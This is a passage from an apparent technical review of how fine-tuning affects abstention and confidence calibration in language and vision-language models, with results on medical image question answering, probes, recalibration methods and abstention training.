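The result most favourable to LoRA comes from *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), in which the small text model BERT learned several tasks in sequence. Average forgetting was 19.9% under full fine-tuning and 0.6% under LoRA, though LoRA also ended with lower accuracy (59.5% against 64.5%). *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that the two methods forgot about equally when LoRA covered all the attention and linear layers. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), which trained a text model on clinical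 guidelines, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. The gap was largest on an instruction-following test, which is worrying for abstention because many systems rely on a prompt instruction to make the model decline when unsure.

For medical images, *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) reports that a Qwen model tuned with LoRA on one medical dataset lost over 50% of its performance on that dataset after further tuning on pathology questions. The paper proposes a competing method, and the experiment used 15 passes over the data, so this loss may be close to a worst case. None of these comparisons measured abstention.

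### Fast recovery in a text-only model

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, asked whether a model can still recognise unanswerable questions after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text-only model, on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. Its willingness to decline questions with false premises, which they call honesty, fell sharply.

Shi and colleagues then trained the tuned model on examples where the right reply was "I don't know", and honesty rebounded after about 60 gradient steps. They infer that the model could still distinguish questions it could answer from those it couldn't, and had lost only the ability to express this. That is plausible, but 60 steps may also be enough to teach a crude new rule of declining questions that look unusual. Giving the same 60 steps to a model that had never learned to abstain would help distinguish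 between these explanations.

The probes are better evidence. Shi and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on the tuned model's activations, and these separated answerable from unanswerable questions well at every layer. Probes trained on the original model still worked when applied unchanged to the tuned one, so fine-tuning had left the relevant pattern of activations largely in place. The result held for both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

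### Restoring selected neurons

If the weights that govern expression are the only damaged part, copying their old values back should help. The method that Shi and colleagues built on this idea first scores how much each neuron matters to a task by the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to its weights. It computes one score, $s^{\text{hon}}$, from 128 honesty examples and another, $s^{\text{task}}$, from 128 examples of the specialist task, and ranks neurons by

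$$r = s^{\text{hon}} \log \frac{s^{\text{hon}}}{s^{\text{task}}}$$

A neuron that scores 0.4 for honesty and 0.1 for the task gets 0.55, while one that scores 0.4 on both gets 0 because restoring it could harm the specialist skill. The method takes the top half of the neurons in each layer, keeps only the 40% of layers where fine-tuning moved those neurons most, and resets the remaining neurons to their values before fine-tuning. This resets 20% of the parameters. A final correction adjusts the restored weights so that they work with the neighbouring weights that fine-tuning changed.

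For a model tuned on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the repair took under four minutes and left accuracy on the medical task unchanged. Averaged over five tests, the gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions widened from 34.6 to 46.2 points. Shi and colleagues report that the repair recovered 33.25% of the lost honesty, but their main results omit the original model's scores, which are needed to check that figure.

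They also report F1, which combines how many unanswerable questions a model catches with how many of its refusals are justified. F1 can reward blanket refusal. On a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, a model that refuses everything scores 66.7%. If $F$ is the F1 score and $g$ the refusal gap, both as fractions, the refusal rate on unanswerable questions in such a test is

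$$r_u = \frac{F(1-g)}{2(1-F)}$$

and the rate on answerable ones is $r_u - g$. Four of the five tests seem to have this even split, since a baseline that refused almost everything scored 67% to 70% on them. On that assumption, the reported scores imply these approximate refusal rates:

| Test | Unanswerable: tuned → repaired | Answerable: tuned → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| False premises | 50% → 84% | 22% → 59% |
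| Invented concepts | 33% → 74% | 12% → 34% |
| Ordinary questions altered to be unanswerable | 39% → 72% | 9% → 31% |
| Questions with no known answer | 54% → 85% | 6% → 20% |

So the repaired model caught far more unanswerable questions, but it also turned away many answerable ones. On false premises, the gap actually shrank.

The choice of neurons also matters less than the name Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration suggests. When the researchers restored randomly chosen neurons and kept the final correction, the average gap on the MedMCQA model still rose to 40.4 points, about half the full improvement. Copying weights from the original model may also restore a lost ability rather than uncover one that survived, so the claim that the ability survived rests mainly on the probes.

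### Judging knowledge that has just changed

A later text-only study, *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), seems to support the opposite conclusion. Before models answered a question, Fu, Wu and colleagues asked them whether they could answer it correctly. The score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They used AUROC to measure how well this score predicted which questions the model would get right.

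Ordinary fine-tuning on factual answers raised accuracy in all seven models and lowered AUROC in six. Five of them are shown here, with the effect of further training on the yes/no judgement itself:

| Model | Accuracy, before → after factual training | AUROC before | AUROC after factual training | AUROC after judgement training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
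| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The errors included underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Among the questions Qwen2.5-7B got wrong, the share it claimed it could answer fell from 51% before factual training to 36% after. But among the questions it got right, the share it said it could not answer rose from 20% to 39%. Qwen2.5-32B became more overconfident, claiming after training that it could answer 73% of the questions it got wrong, up from 62%.

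Harder training did more damage. After five passes over 5,000 trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on new questions fell from 67% to 55%, and the AUROC of its yes/no judgement fell from 0.69 to 0.52. In three other runs with a different batch size, the yes/no AUROC averaged 0.63. The probability the model gave its own answers also became less informative, with its AUROC falling from 0.73 to 0.54.

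Fu and colleagues' remedy is to train the judgement on several copies of the model, saved as its knowledge changes, so that the same question may be answerable for one copy but not for another. After a final round of reinforcement learning, AUROC on new questions reached 0.81. But when the researchers trained the judgement only once and then gave the model two more batches of facts, AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75. Retraining the judgement after each batch kept AUROC at 0.80. Judgement training did not help two LLaMA-2 models, whose AUROC started barely above 0.5.

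### How both results can be true

Shi and colleagues used questions that nobody could answer properly, such as those with a false premise. Fine-tuning doesn't make these questions answerable, so the labels used to train a probe on the original model stay correct. Fu and colleagues asked whether a particular model would answer correctly, which fine-tuning changes.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and predicts without error which ones it will get right. Fine-tuning then corrects 20 of its 40 wrong answers and causes it to get 10 of the original 60 wrong, but leaves its predictions unchanged. It now gets 70 questions right but predicts success on only 50 of them, and it also predicts success on 10 of the 30 it gets wrong. The AUROC of its predictions falls from 1 to 0.69 because they still describe the model as it was before fine-tuning.

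The two studies also measured different things. Shi and colleagues looked for information in the activations, whereas Fu and colleagues scored the tuned models' output and did not probe their activations. A weaker yes/no answer could therefore occur even if the internal signal is intact, and is roughly what one would expect from Shi and colleagues' account of damaged expression. Researchers could test whether the signal is intact by training a probe for correctness on the original model, applying it to Fu and colleagues' tuned models, and scoring it against what those models now get right.

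Until someone does, the two studies are best read as covering different failures. A specialist model may still detect that a question about the kidneys can't be answered from a chest X-ray, as abstention requires, but be poorly calibrated about which lung diseases it has learned to recognise.

### Vision-language models that answer anyway

*From Knowing to Abstaining* provides similar evidence for models that take images, though it tests general models, not specialist ones. Its benchmark pairs unedited photographs with questions, half of which are unanswerable because something is hidden, too small or out of view. Eight open models abstained on an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable questions when asked them directly, but flagged 78.0% when asked whether a viewer could reliably answer from the image. For three closed models, the figures were 16.3% and 94.9%. Hidden knowledge does not explain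 all of the difference, because the second prompt also made the models too cautious. The closed models wrongly rejected 31.6% of answerable questions.

The researchers then averaged the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-3B just before it began to reply, separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction. The direction found with the "can a viewer answer?" prompt separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.92. The same direction reached 0.90 when the model had received only the plain question and was about to answer it regardless.

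They first tried to use this signal by adding a training penalty that pulled the activations for plain questions towards their positions under the other prompt, but the share of correct decisions to answer or abstain rose only from 76.7% to 77.3%. They had more success with a method called Rep2Act, which makes the model output a token for "answerable" or "unanswerable" before anything else. Training rewards a wide margin between the two tokens and a reply consistent with the choice. Correct decisions rose from 56.7% to 86.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on ordinary image questions hardly changed.

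The gains were smaller on two other benchmarks, where correct decisions rose from 53.3% to 56.8% and from 50.6% to 55.4%. Rep2Act's AUROC for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones was 0.93 on its own benchmark but only 0.57 and 0.58 on these two. This casts some doubt on the idea that the model already has a general ability to recognize unanswerable questions and only needs a way to express it. Part of what the method learned may be specific to the kinds of missing evidence in its own benchmark's photographs.

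The plant model described earlier comes closer to the specialist case. Without empty-list training, it never rejected a wrong disease name, but its probabilities still distinguished wrong names from right ones better than chance. The model therefore had some information about the mismatch that did not affect its output. The untuned model never rejected a wrong name either, so fine-tuning did not create this disconnect.

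### Medical images made steadily worse

Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, looked for the signal in medical models. They took images that a model had classified correctly and confidently, then added noise or blur in 14 steps, ending with a black square. They tested each image with and without an option to abstain, and the results below are from the tests with that option. They screened MedGemma, LLaVA-Med and the general model Ovis, but only MedGemma gave enough confident, correct answers to study. LLaVA-Med was uncertain about nearly every image, and Ovis abstained on every retinal photograph, even undamaged ones.

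For each set of images, Hao and Floresca found the step at which the share of confident right answers fell to the accuracy a model could get by always giving the most common answer. They recorded how often MedGemma still answered at that step, and trained probes to predict from its activations whether it would answer or abstain.

| Images | Damage | Still answered | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
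| Retina | Noise | 64.8% | 0.90–0.95 |
| Retina | Blur | 16.0% | 0.99 |
| Radiology | Noise | 84.4% | 0.97 |
| Radiology | Blur | 86.7% | 0.90 |
| Skin | Noise | 100% | No abstentions to predict |
| Skin | Blur | 100% | No abstentions to predict |

Answering at this point can be reasonable. On the noisy radiology images, MedGemma answered 84.4% of the questions, and its wrong answers made up only 17.2% of all questions. The skin results are worse. It answered every question and got nearly two thirds wrong.

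The high AUROCs measure how well a probe predicts MedGemma's own choice, not whether the image still contains enough evidence. A model that abstained for reasons unrelated to the evidence would be just as predictable, and MedGemma may have done this. It abstained on all 256 black squares that had replaced retinal photographs when the abstention option was listed last, but on none of them when the researchers moved the option to the top or middle of the list.

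Activations from the *undamaged* images also predicted whether MedGemma would abstain once the images were damaged, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83. The undamaged images had lost no evidence, so some of what the probes detect must be a feature of the case or the question. One such feature is the correct answer, which was a disease grade for the retinal photographs and yes or no for the radiology questions. The activations predicted abstention better than the correct answer alone did, though only slightly better for the blurred retinal photographs.

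### Information that a model does not use

A probe has its own weights and its own training labels, so it can find a pattern in the activations that the model's output ignores. Suppose that two numbers in a model's activations are $x$, the visible evidence for fluid, which ranges from −2 to 2, and $y$, which is 1 for answerable questions and −1 for unanswerable ones. Suppose also that the logit of "fluid" exceeds the logit of "cannot tell" by

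$$5 + x + 0 \cdot y$$

A probe that reads $y$ separates the questions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But the difference between the logits is never below 3, so this model would always choose "fluid" over "cannot tell", and changing $y$ would not change that choice. In a real network, later layers could also use $y$ for something else.

The information may not even concern answerability. *From Knowing to Abstaining* checks existing benchmarks by training probes on activations from the question and its options, with the image left out. On MM-UPD, the benchmark of unsolvable questions described earlier, the wording and options were enough for these probes to identify questions with a missing right answer 99.8% of the time. In another benchmark, an image-only probe reached 99.7% because table cells had been blanked out. Shi and colleagues' probes may have a similar problem, since questions with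 false premises may simply be worded oddly, and a tuned model could preserve a representation of odd wording without representing its own limits. Comparing the probes with a simple classifier trained only on the words would show how much of their success depends on the language model.

To show that a model uses a signal, researchers need to change its activations and see whether the output changes. Fu and colleagues did a version of this with Qwen2.5-7B. They corrupted the subject of a question, restored the original activations one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's yes/no judgement recovered. It recovered most at layers 20 and 21 of 28. This held for six wordings of the prompt, but the test used only 40 questions. Activations at those layers therefore influence what the model says about its own knowledge, at least for those prompts.

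To run the equivalent experiment on specialist vision-language models, researchers would find the activation direction for unanswerable questions in a general model, fine-tune that model on medical images, and then push its activations along the same direction. If the model again abstained on unanswerable questions but not on answerable ones, and a random push of the same size had no effect, fine-tuning would have removed the habit of abstaining but not the ability to recognise unanswerable questions. None of the studies here ran that test, so the claim that specialist models keep this ability is still inferred from text-only models and from general models without specialist fine-tuning.

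## Trials of recalibrating confidence

A hospital can correct a model's confidence scores without knowing why they are wrong. Suppose the hospital tests the model on a few hundred questions with known answers, and the answers given at 95% confidence are right 60% of the time. Software can then report 60% whenever the model reports 95%. This method, called post-hoc calibration, does not change the model's answers, so it cannot restore missing abstentions.

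### Three ways to correct a score

For a single confidence $c$, temperature scaling (dividing the logits by $T$) gives

$$f(c) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

so a $T$ above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a slope $k$ and a shift $b$:

$$f(c) = \sigma(kc + b)$$

Both methods fit their parameters by minimising cross-entropy on the labelled answers. Isotonic regression does not assume a particular curve. It chooses the values $f(c_i)$ that minimise $\sum_i (f(c_i) - a_i)^2$, where $a_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and requires only that $f$ never falls as confidence $c$ rises. In practice it merges neighbouring groups of answers whenever the more confident group is less accurate.

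The following example is invented. A model gives 100 labelled answers, 25 at each of four confidence levels.

| Original confidence | Right | Temperature ($T = 7.3$) | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 of 25 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 9 of 25 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 15 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 20 of 25 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| **ECE** | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0 |
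| **AUROC** | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Temperature scaling does worst here because it cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below it, and the model is right less than half the time at its two lower confidence levels. Isotonic regression fits perfectly, but only on the answers used to fit it. With few labelled answers, it also overfits to noise in the sample.

Recalibration hardly changes AUROC. If the recalibration function $f$ is strictly increasing, then $f(c_i) > f(c_j)$ exactly when $c_i > c_j$, so every right answer keeps its rank relative to every wrong one. A hospital that rechecks the 30% of answers with the lowest confidence will therefore recheck the same ones after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression can create ties, so its AUROC differs slightly. Temperature scaling over several options is a partial exception, because the top probability depends on all the logits. At $T = 2$,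 an answer with probability 0.52 against three rivals at 0.16 drops to 0.38, while an answer tied with a single rival at 0.50 stays there and now ranks higher.

### Eight general models on medical questions

Byun and colleagues tried these corrections on 2,012 questions from three medical collections, VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019. A third of the questions were yes/no and the rest were open-ended. In the table, confidence means agreement among sampled answers.

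| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56% | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65% | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| InternVL3-8B | 62% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| InternVL3-38B | 55% | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47% | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Larger models were not consistently less overconfident. In 15 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, adaptive calibration error (ACE) improved in 8 and worsened in 7. AUROC fell with every increase in size. One likely reason is that larger models repeat themselves more. On yes/no questions, Qwen3-VL-32B had a mean confidence of 0.99, which leaves very little variation for ranking its answers, and its AUROC was 0.52.

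Prompting did little more. Byun and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, warned them that confident errors would be punished, had them describe their confidence in words, and asked for their confidence in a second turn. None of these helped consistently. Asking for three guesses with a probability for each helped somewhat, but among the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models it lowered ECE on open questions only from 0.419 to 0.356.

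The measured overconfidence on open questions is probably a little exaggerated, because the small language model that graded the answers was strict. A human expert checked 125 of its judgements, deliberately including disputed ones, and found that the model had rejected 19 acceptable answers and accepted 6 unacceptable ones.

Post-hoc calibration reduced the error far more than any prompt. Byun and colleagues used cross-validation, so they scored each correction on questions that had played no part in fitting it. These are the averages for stated confidence in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models:

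| Questions and measure | Uncorrected | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, ECE | 0.243 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Yes/no, ACE | 0.243 | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| Open, ECE | 0.419 | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Open, ACE | 0.418 | 0.100 | 0.096 |

The two measures agree before correction but not after it. The higher ACE does not necessarily mean that much miscalibration remains, because each round of testing used only about 134 yes/no questions. Ten equally filled bins would hold about 13 answers each. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated model that is right 70% of the time would show an average gap of about 0.10 by chance.

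### Adding a signal from the image

To improve the ranking as well, a correction needs information that the confidence score lacks. Byun and colleagues used a hallucination score $h$, which is high when the answer seems not to depend on the image. It comes from ten answers to the original image and ten to a slightly altered copy, and measures the entropy of a distribution that contrasts the meanings of the two sets. They then fitted Platt scaling with two inputs:

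$$f(c, h) = \sigma(kc + gh + b)$$

The fitted $g$ was never positive, so a higher hallucination score never raised the result. For example, with invented values of $k = 4$, $g = -2$ and $b = -2$, an answer with confidence 0.95 and a hallucination score of 1 gets 0.45, while one with confidence 0.85 and a hallucination score of 0.2 gets 0.73. This reverses their order, which Platt scaling on confidence alone could not do.

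Across the eight models, AUROC rose by 5.3 points on average, and by 7.3 on open questions. The gain on open questions was largest for stated confidence, at 10.1 points, partly because stated confidence had initially ranked answers poorly. Calibration error was about the same as with ordinary Platt scaling.

On yes/no questions, the hallucination score gave inconsistent results and slightly lowered AUROC for LLaVA-NeXT-7B's stated confidence. Replacing it with the margin between the logits for "yes" and "no" raised AUROC by a further 0.15 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.06 for InternVL3-8B, so the useful signal depends on the question format. Recalibration needs only modest labelling, since results levelled off at 100 to 200 labelled examples, but the hallucination score requires 20 extra generations for every question a clinician asks.

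### Training the confidence itself

Training can change the ranking of answers by confidence without a second signal at run time. Senoglu and colleagues fine-tuned MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B with the Brier-type loss described earlier. They showed the models each multiple-choice question in four versions, which combined the real image or a black one with the original wrong options or replacements. The model answered each version ten times, and the share it got right, $p$, became the target for its stated confidence. A separate alignment term trained the models to change their confidence between versions by as much as their accuracy changed.

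Both models trained on 4,000 questions from OmniMedVQA. The other two test sets supplied no training data.

| Model and test set | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, OmniMedVQA | 71% → 81% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.63 → 0.93 |
| MedGemma, PMC-VQA | 46% → 46% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.53 → 0.64 |
| MedGemma, MedXpertQA | 24% → 23% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.49 → 0.51 |
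| Qwen2-VL, OmniMedVQA | 59% → 66% | 0.381 → 0.136 | 0.57 → 0.88 |
| Qwen2-VL, PMC-VQA | 49% → 49% | 0.504 → 0.058 | 0.52 → 0.70 |
| Qwen2-VL, MedXpertQA | 20% → 19% | 0.790 → 0.314 | 0.50 → 0.49 |

The ECE results are less impressive than they look. The loss includes an "anchor" that pulls confidence towards 0.5, to stop it collapsing to the extremes. Without the alignment term, the best confidence for a question would be the minimum of

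$$\lambda (c-p)^2 + (1-\lambda)(c-0.5)^2$$

which is $c = \lambda p + 0.5(1-\lambda)$. For MedGemma $\lambda$ was 0.2, so a question that the model always answers correctly would get a confidence of only 0.6. The alignment term counteracts this, but ECE was still lowest on PMC-VQA, where accuracy happens to be near 50%. A model that stated 0.5 for every answer would have had an average ECE of 0.159 at Qwen2-VL's accuracies, slightly better than the 0.169 that training achieved.

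AUROC is the better evidence, since a model that always stated a confidence of 0.5 would have an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. AUROC improved very substantially on OmniMedVQA, but much of the gain disappeared on PMC-VQA, and nothing useful remained on MedXpertQA, a set of harder exam questions. Part of what the models learned may have been which kinds of OmniMedVQA questions they tend to get right, which would help little on other datasets.

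Training a model's confidence can also make its answers worse, through the forgetting described in the previous section. Senoglu and colleagues therefore penalised departures from the original model's answer probabilities. Without that penalty, MedGemma's accuracy fell by 15 points on PMC-VQA, and about 22% of Qwen2-VL's replies gave confidence in the wrong format.

*Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (Basu, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) introduces CalibPrompt, which calibrates CLIP-type medical classifiers during prompt tuning. The method adds two penalties to the cross-entropy loss and trains on eight images per class. The researchers report better calibration across four models and five datasets, without a drastic change in accuracy.

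One penalty compares the average probability given to each class with how often that class occurs, after smoothing. This only weakly constrains confidence in single images. If two classes are equally common, a classifier can satisfy it exactly by giving a probability of 1 to one class for half the images and to the other class for the rest, even if every answer is wrong. The other penalty pushes the class descriptions apart, because Basu and colleagues found that prompt tuning had made them more alike and that greater similarity went with higher calibration error. The earlier argument about CLIP implies the opposite, that pushing descriptions apart should widen the gaps that produce high confidence. Basu and colleagues' evidence is a correlation across a few training losses, so it does not show which account is right.

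Before tuning, BioMedCLIP was overconfident on one chest X-ray set, with a mean confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 84%, while MedCLIP was underconfident, with a mean confidence of 50% and an accuracy of 79%. A fixed rule such as "lower every score by ten points" would make MedCLIP's calibration worse.

### How many cases a score can release

A hospital may care less about calibration error than about how many answers it can use without review. *Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) measured this for five general models and seven kinds of confidence score. Software releases an answer if its score clears a threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. The table shows the largest share of cases the software could release using any one kind of score, with at most 20% of the released answers wrong.

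| Images | Accuracy | Released, best score | Released, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology (SLAKE) | 60.9% | 34.6% | 76.1% |
| Mixed clinical (GMAI-MMBench) | 47.2% | 4.5% | 59.0% |
| Pathology (PATH-VQA) | 39.5% | 1.3% | 49.4% |

The last column is accuracy divided by 0.8, because with a perfect ranking the system would release every right answer and then add wrong ones until they made up a fifth of the answers released. Low accuracy explains only part of the poor result on pathology. Half of those cases could in principle be released at this tolerance, but the scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to achieve this.

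BICR, a probe trained to lower its confidence when the image is blank, scored best on radiology, although its ECE there was 0.21, against 0.03 for a rival probe that released only 23.8% of cases. The number released depends on how the most confident answers are ranked, and rescaling doesn't change the ranking. Khanmohammadi and colleagues confirmed this on the mixed clinical images, using a score read from the model's own judgement of its answer. A temperature fitted on everyday photographs reduced the score's ECE from 0.32 to about the level of the trained probes, but the score still released essentially no cases. Du and colleagues' questioning method, described earlier, likewise reduced ECE much more than it improved ranking.

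The third of radiology cases that the software released also has less clinical content than a reader might assume. With a separate threshold for each type of question, the software could release every answer about the kind of scan and none about whether the scan showed an abnormality.

A 20% error rate is high for clinical use. At 10%, BICR released 12.1% of radiology cases, 0.9% of mixed ones and no pathology.

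*Answer, Clarify, or Abstain*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, separates two reasons for withholding an answer. The system asks for clarification if the image or text is corrupted, and abstains if the input is sound but the model is uncertain. A clinician can often fix the first problem by uploading the right scan. A small network estimates how reliable the answer is from the frozen model's internal activations. In tests on four medical models with chest X-rays, CT and retinal images, it raised AUROC by up to 6 to 8 points over entropy-based scores and needed fewer than 500 labelled examples to adapt. Researchers would have to count how often the system confuses corrupted inputs with hard questions to show that it also asks for a better image at the right times.

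### Corrections fitted on other questions

Every correction uses one set of questions to estimate how often answers at a given confidence are right. It stays valid on another set only if the relationship between confidence and accuracy is the same.

The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can vary with question format. Qwen3-VL-8B's mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 21 points on yes/no questions and by 40 on open questions. Subtracting 21 points from its confidence on open questions would still leave it overconfident by about 19 points. Byun and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting corrections separately for each format. When they fitted the two-input correction on one of their three collections and applied it to the others, the choice of collection made fairly little difference. This result is encouraging, but it is a mild test because all three collections consist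 of radiology questions.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested a much larger shift, with probes trained on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs. They applied a fixed cut-off to the two best-calibrated probes without using any medical labels. The error rate was at most 20% in 16 of 28 combinations of model, probe and dataset, but exceeded 20% in the other 12 and reached 72.3% in one of them.

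Labelled medical questions help, but a threshold set on a small sample can fail on new questions. In a further analysis, Khanmohammadi and colleagues set each threshold on one half of the questions and tested it on the other. The loosest threshold that met the 20% limit on the first half exceeded it on the second in 14 of 36 cases. A stricter rule that allowed for sampling error exceeded the limit in only 1 of 20 cases, but it released fewer answers. The next table uses the stricter rule and compares two ways to use the same number of medical labels on BICR.

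| Images | Labelled questions | Released, labels used for threshold only | Released, probe also retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 1,000 | 6.8% | 37.6% |
| Mixed clinical | 2,500 | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| Pathology | 2,500 | 0.0% | 11.4% |

Retraining on medical questions made the larger difference, and it released some pathology cases after all. But on radiology, a control that combined the original score with the text of the question released 29.2%, so most of the gain there may come from recognising easy kinds of question rather than judging the image better. The radiology test also reused images from the labelled half with new questions. When the researchers required the guarantee to hold for new images, the retrained probe released 30.6% and the original probe released none.

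A correction that uses confidence alone cannot account for a shift that lowers accuracy but leaves confidence unchanged. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) found that a general model's confidence, whether stated or read from token probabilities, did not reflect a loss of visual information. Confidence also stayed flat in the tests that replaced the right answer with "none of the above", even though MedGemma-4B's accuracy fell from 37% to 6%. A correction fitted on the original questions would convert MedGemma-4B's scores to about 37% on both the original and the altered questions, because its only input had not changed.

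## Trials of teaching a model to abstain

Recalibration changes the confidence score attached to an answer but not the answer itself. To get "I cannot tell from this image" back, a developer has to change the prompt, the model's weights, its activations or the text that reaches the user. Any of these changes can also make the model decline questions it would have answered correctly.

### Asking for it in the prompt

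An instruction is very easy to try. The prompt by Madhusudhan and colleagues that stated consequences for wrong answers worked even better on questions about long documents than on the exam questions described earlier.

| Model | Correct abstention, standard prompt → warning | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 71.2% | 67.3% → 64.6% |
| GPT-5 | 2.0% → 53.5% | 62.9% → 61.2% |
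| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.6% → 37.9% | 58.2% → 59.8% |

The reported loss in accuracy was 1 to 5%, although it reached 7.3 points when Claude also reasoned step by step on the exam questions. Claude did better on those questions with another prompt, which told it to consider whether the evidence was available before answering. It abstained on 62.8% of the unanswerable questions and got 64.3% of the answerable ones right. On documents, the same prompt cut accuracy to 46.4%.

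Prompting works best when the image obviously lacks the evidence needed to answer. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude declined to answer 78.5% of exam questions rewritten to ask about something the image did not contain, but only 26.2% of those where the researchers had masked or cropped out the decisive part of the image. Hospitals are more likely to encounter the second problem, since a badly cropped scan may not look incomplete.

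Smaller models can lose far more accuracy from the same kind of instruction. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) told the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 to refuse if the evidence was insufficient. Its correct-abstention rate on one benchmark rose from 33.2% to 93.8%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 6.1%.

### Fine-tuning on examples of abstention

The direct remedy for a training set without abstentions is to add some. R-Tuning, a text-only method from 2023, first had a model answer the questions in its training set. It then added "I am sure" to the target answers for questions the model got right and "I am unsure" for those it got wrong, and fine-tuned the model on the result. These labels describe what the model knew before fine-tuning, so they can become outdated as its knowledge changes.

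With images, a developer can build questions that no model could answer, whatever it knows. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, did this to stop what they call mirages, replies that treat a blank or unrelated image as if it were the evidence. They argue that ordinary training barely discourages a model from ignoring the image. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image, $A$ the answer and $H$ the entropy. The best model that ignores the image has a higher expected loss than the best model that uses it by

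$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

which is the information the image adds once the question is known. Suppose a perfect reader of the image would always be right. If "no" is correct for 95% of questions of some kind, ignoring the image costs only 0.20 in loss, compared with 0.69 if "yes" and "no" are equally common. And the loss is silent about blank images, because the training set contains none.

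The TIDE method has two stages. The first trains only the network that connects the image encoder to the language model, so that the representation of a question matches the right image better than wrong ones. The second trains LoRA adapters in the language model on 3,000 questions, each shown with its own image, a black image, a different image from the same field and an image from another field. For the last three, the target reply is a sentence declining to answer. The questions come from ten fields, including chest X-rays, pathology slides, documents and video frames.

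To find out which examples matter, the researchers trained the adapters of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different subsets of them, leaving out the first stage. The middle three columns give the share of replies that were mirages.

| Training examples | Blank | Same field | Other field | Right image: declined | Right image: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
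| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% | 56.2% |
| Right and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% | 59.0% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 51.8% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% | 56.8% |

The second row is some of the best causal evidence on the main question, because it compares one multimodal model before and after tuning on a mix that includes medical images. Training on answered questions raised accuracy by 7 points but almost eliminated the model's tendency to detect a wrong image. However, the tuning data covered ten fields, so the model was not specialised in a single one.

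The table also shows that training a model to abstain in one situation may not teach it to abstain in others. A model that learned to decline blank images kept answering questions about the wrong image, and one that learned to decline unanswerable questions about the right image still answered most questions about a blank one. Training on wrong images carried over better. Training with wrong images from the same field, but none from other fields, reduced mirages on images from other fields to 5.0%. Training with both kinds of wrong image, but no blank ones, reduced mirages on blank images to 21.8%.

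Abstention also carried over to new subject matter. Ahmed and colleagues retrained the adapters ten times, each time leaving out one field, and tested them on that field. Over three training runs per field, the mirage rate was always below the original model's and averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for the full method trained on all ten fields. The remaining errors were most common on chest X-rays and in ReXVQA, another of the ten sources. On MMStar, a general benchmark for which the researchers built the wrong-image pairs differently, the full method cut the mirage rate from 38.0% to 5.2% while accuracy stayed at about 57%.

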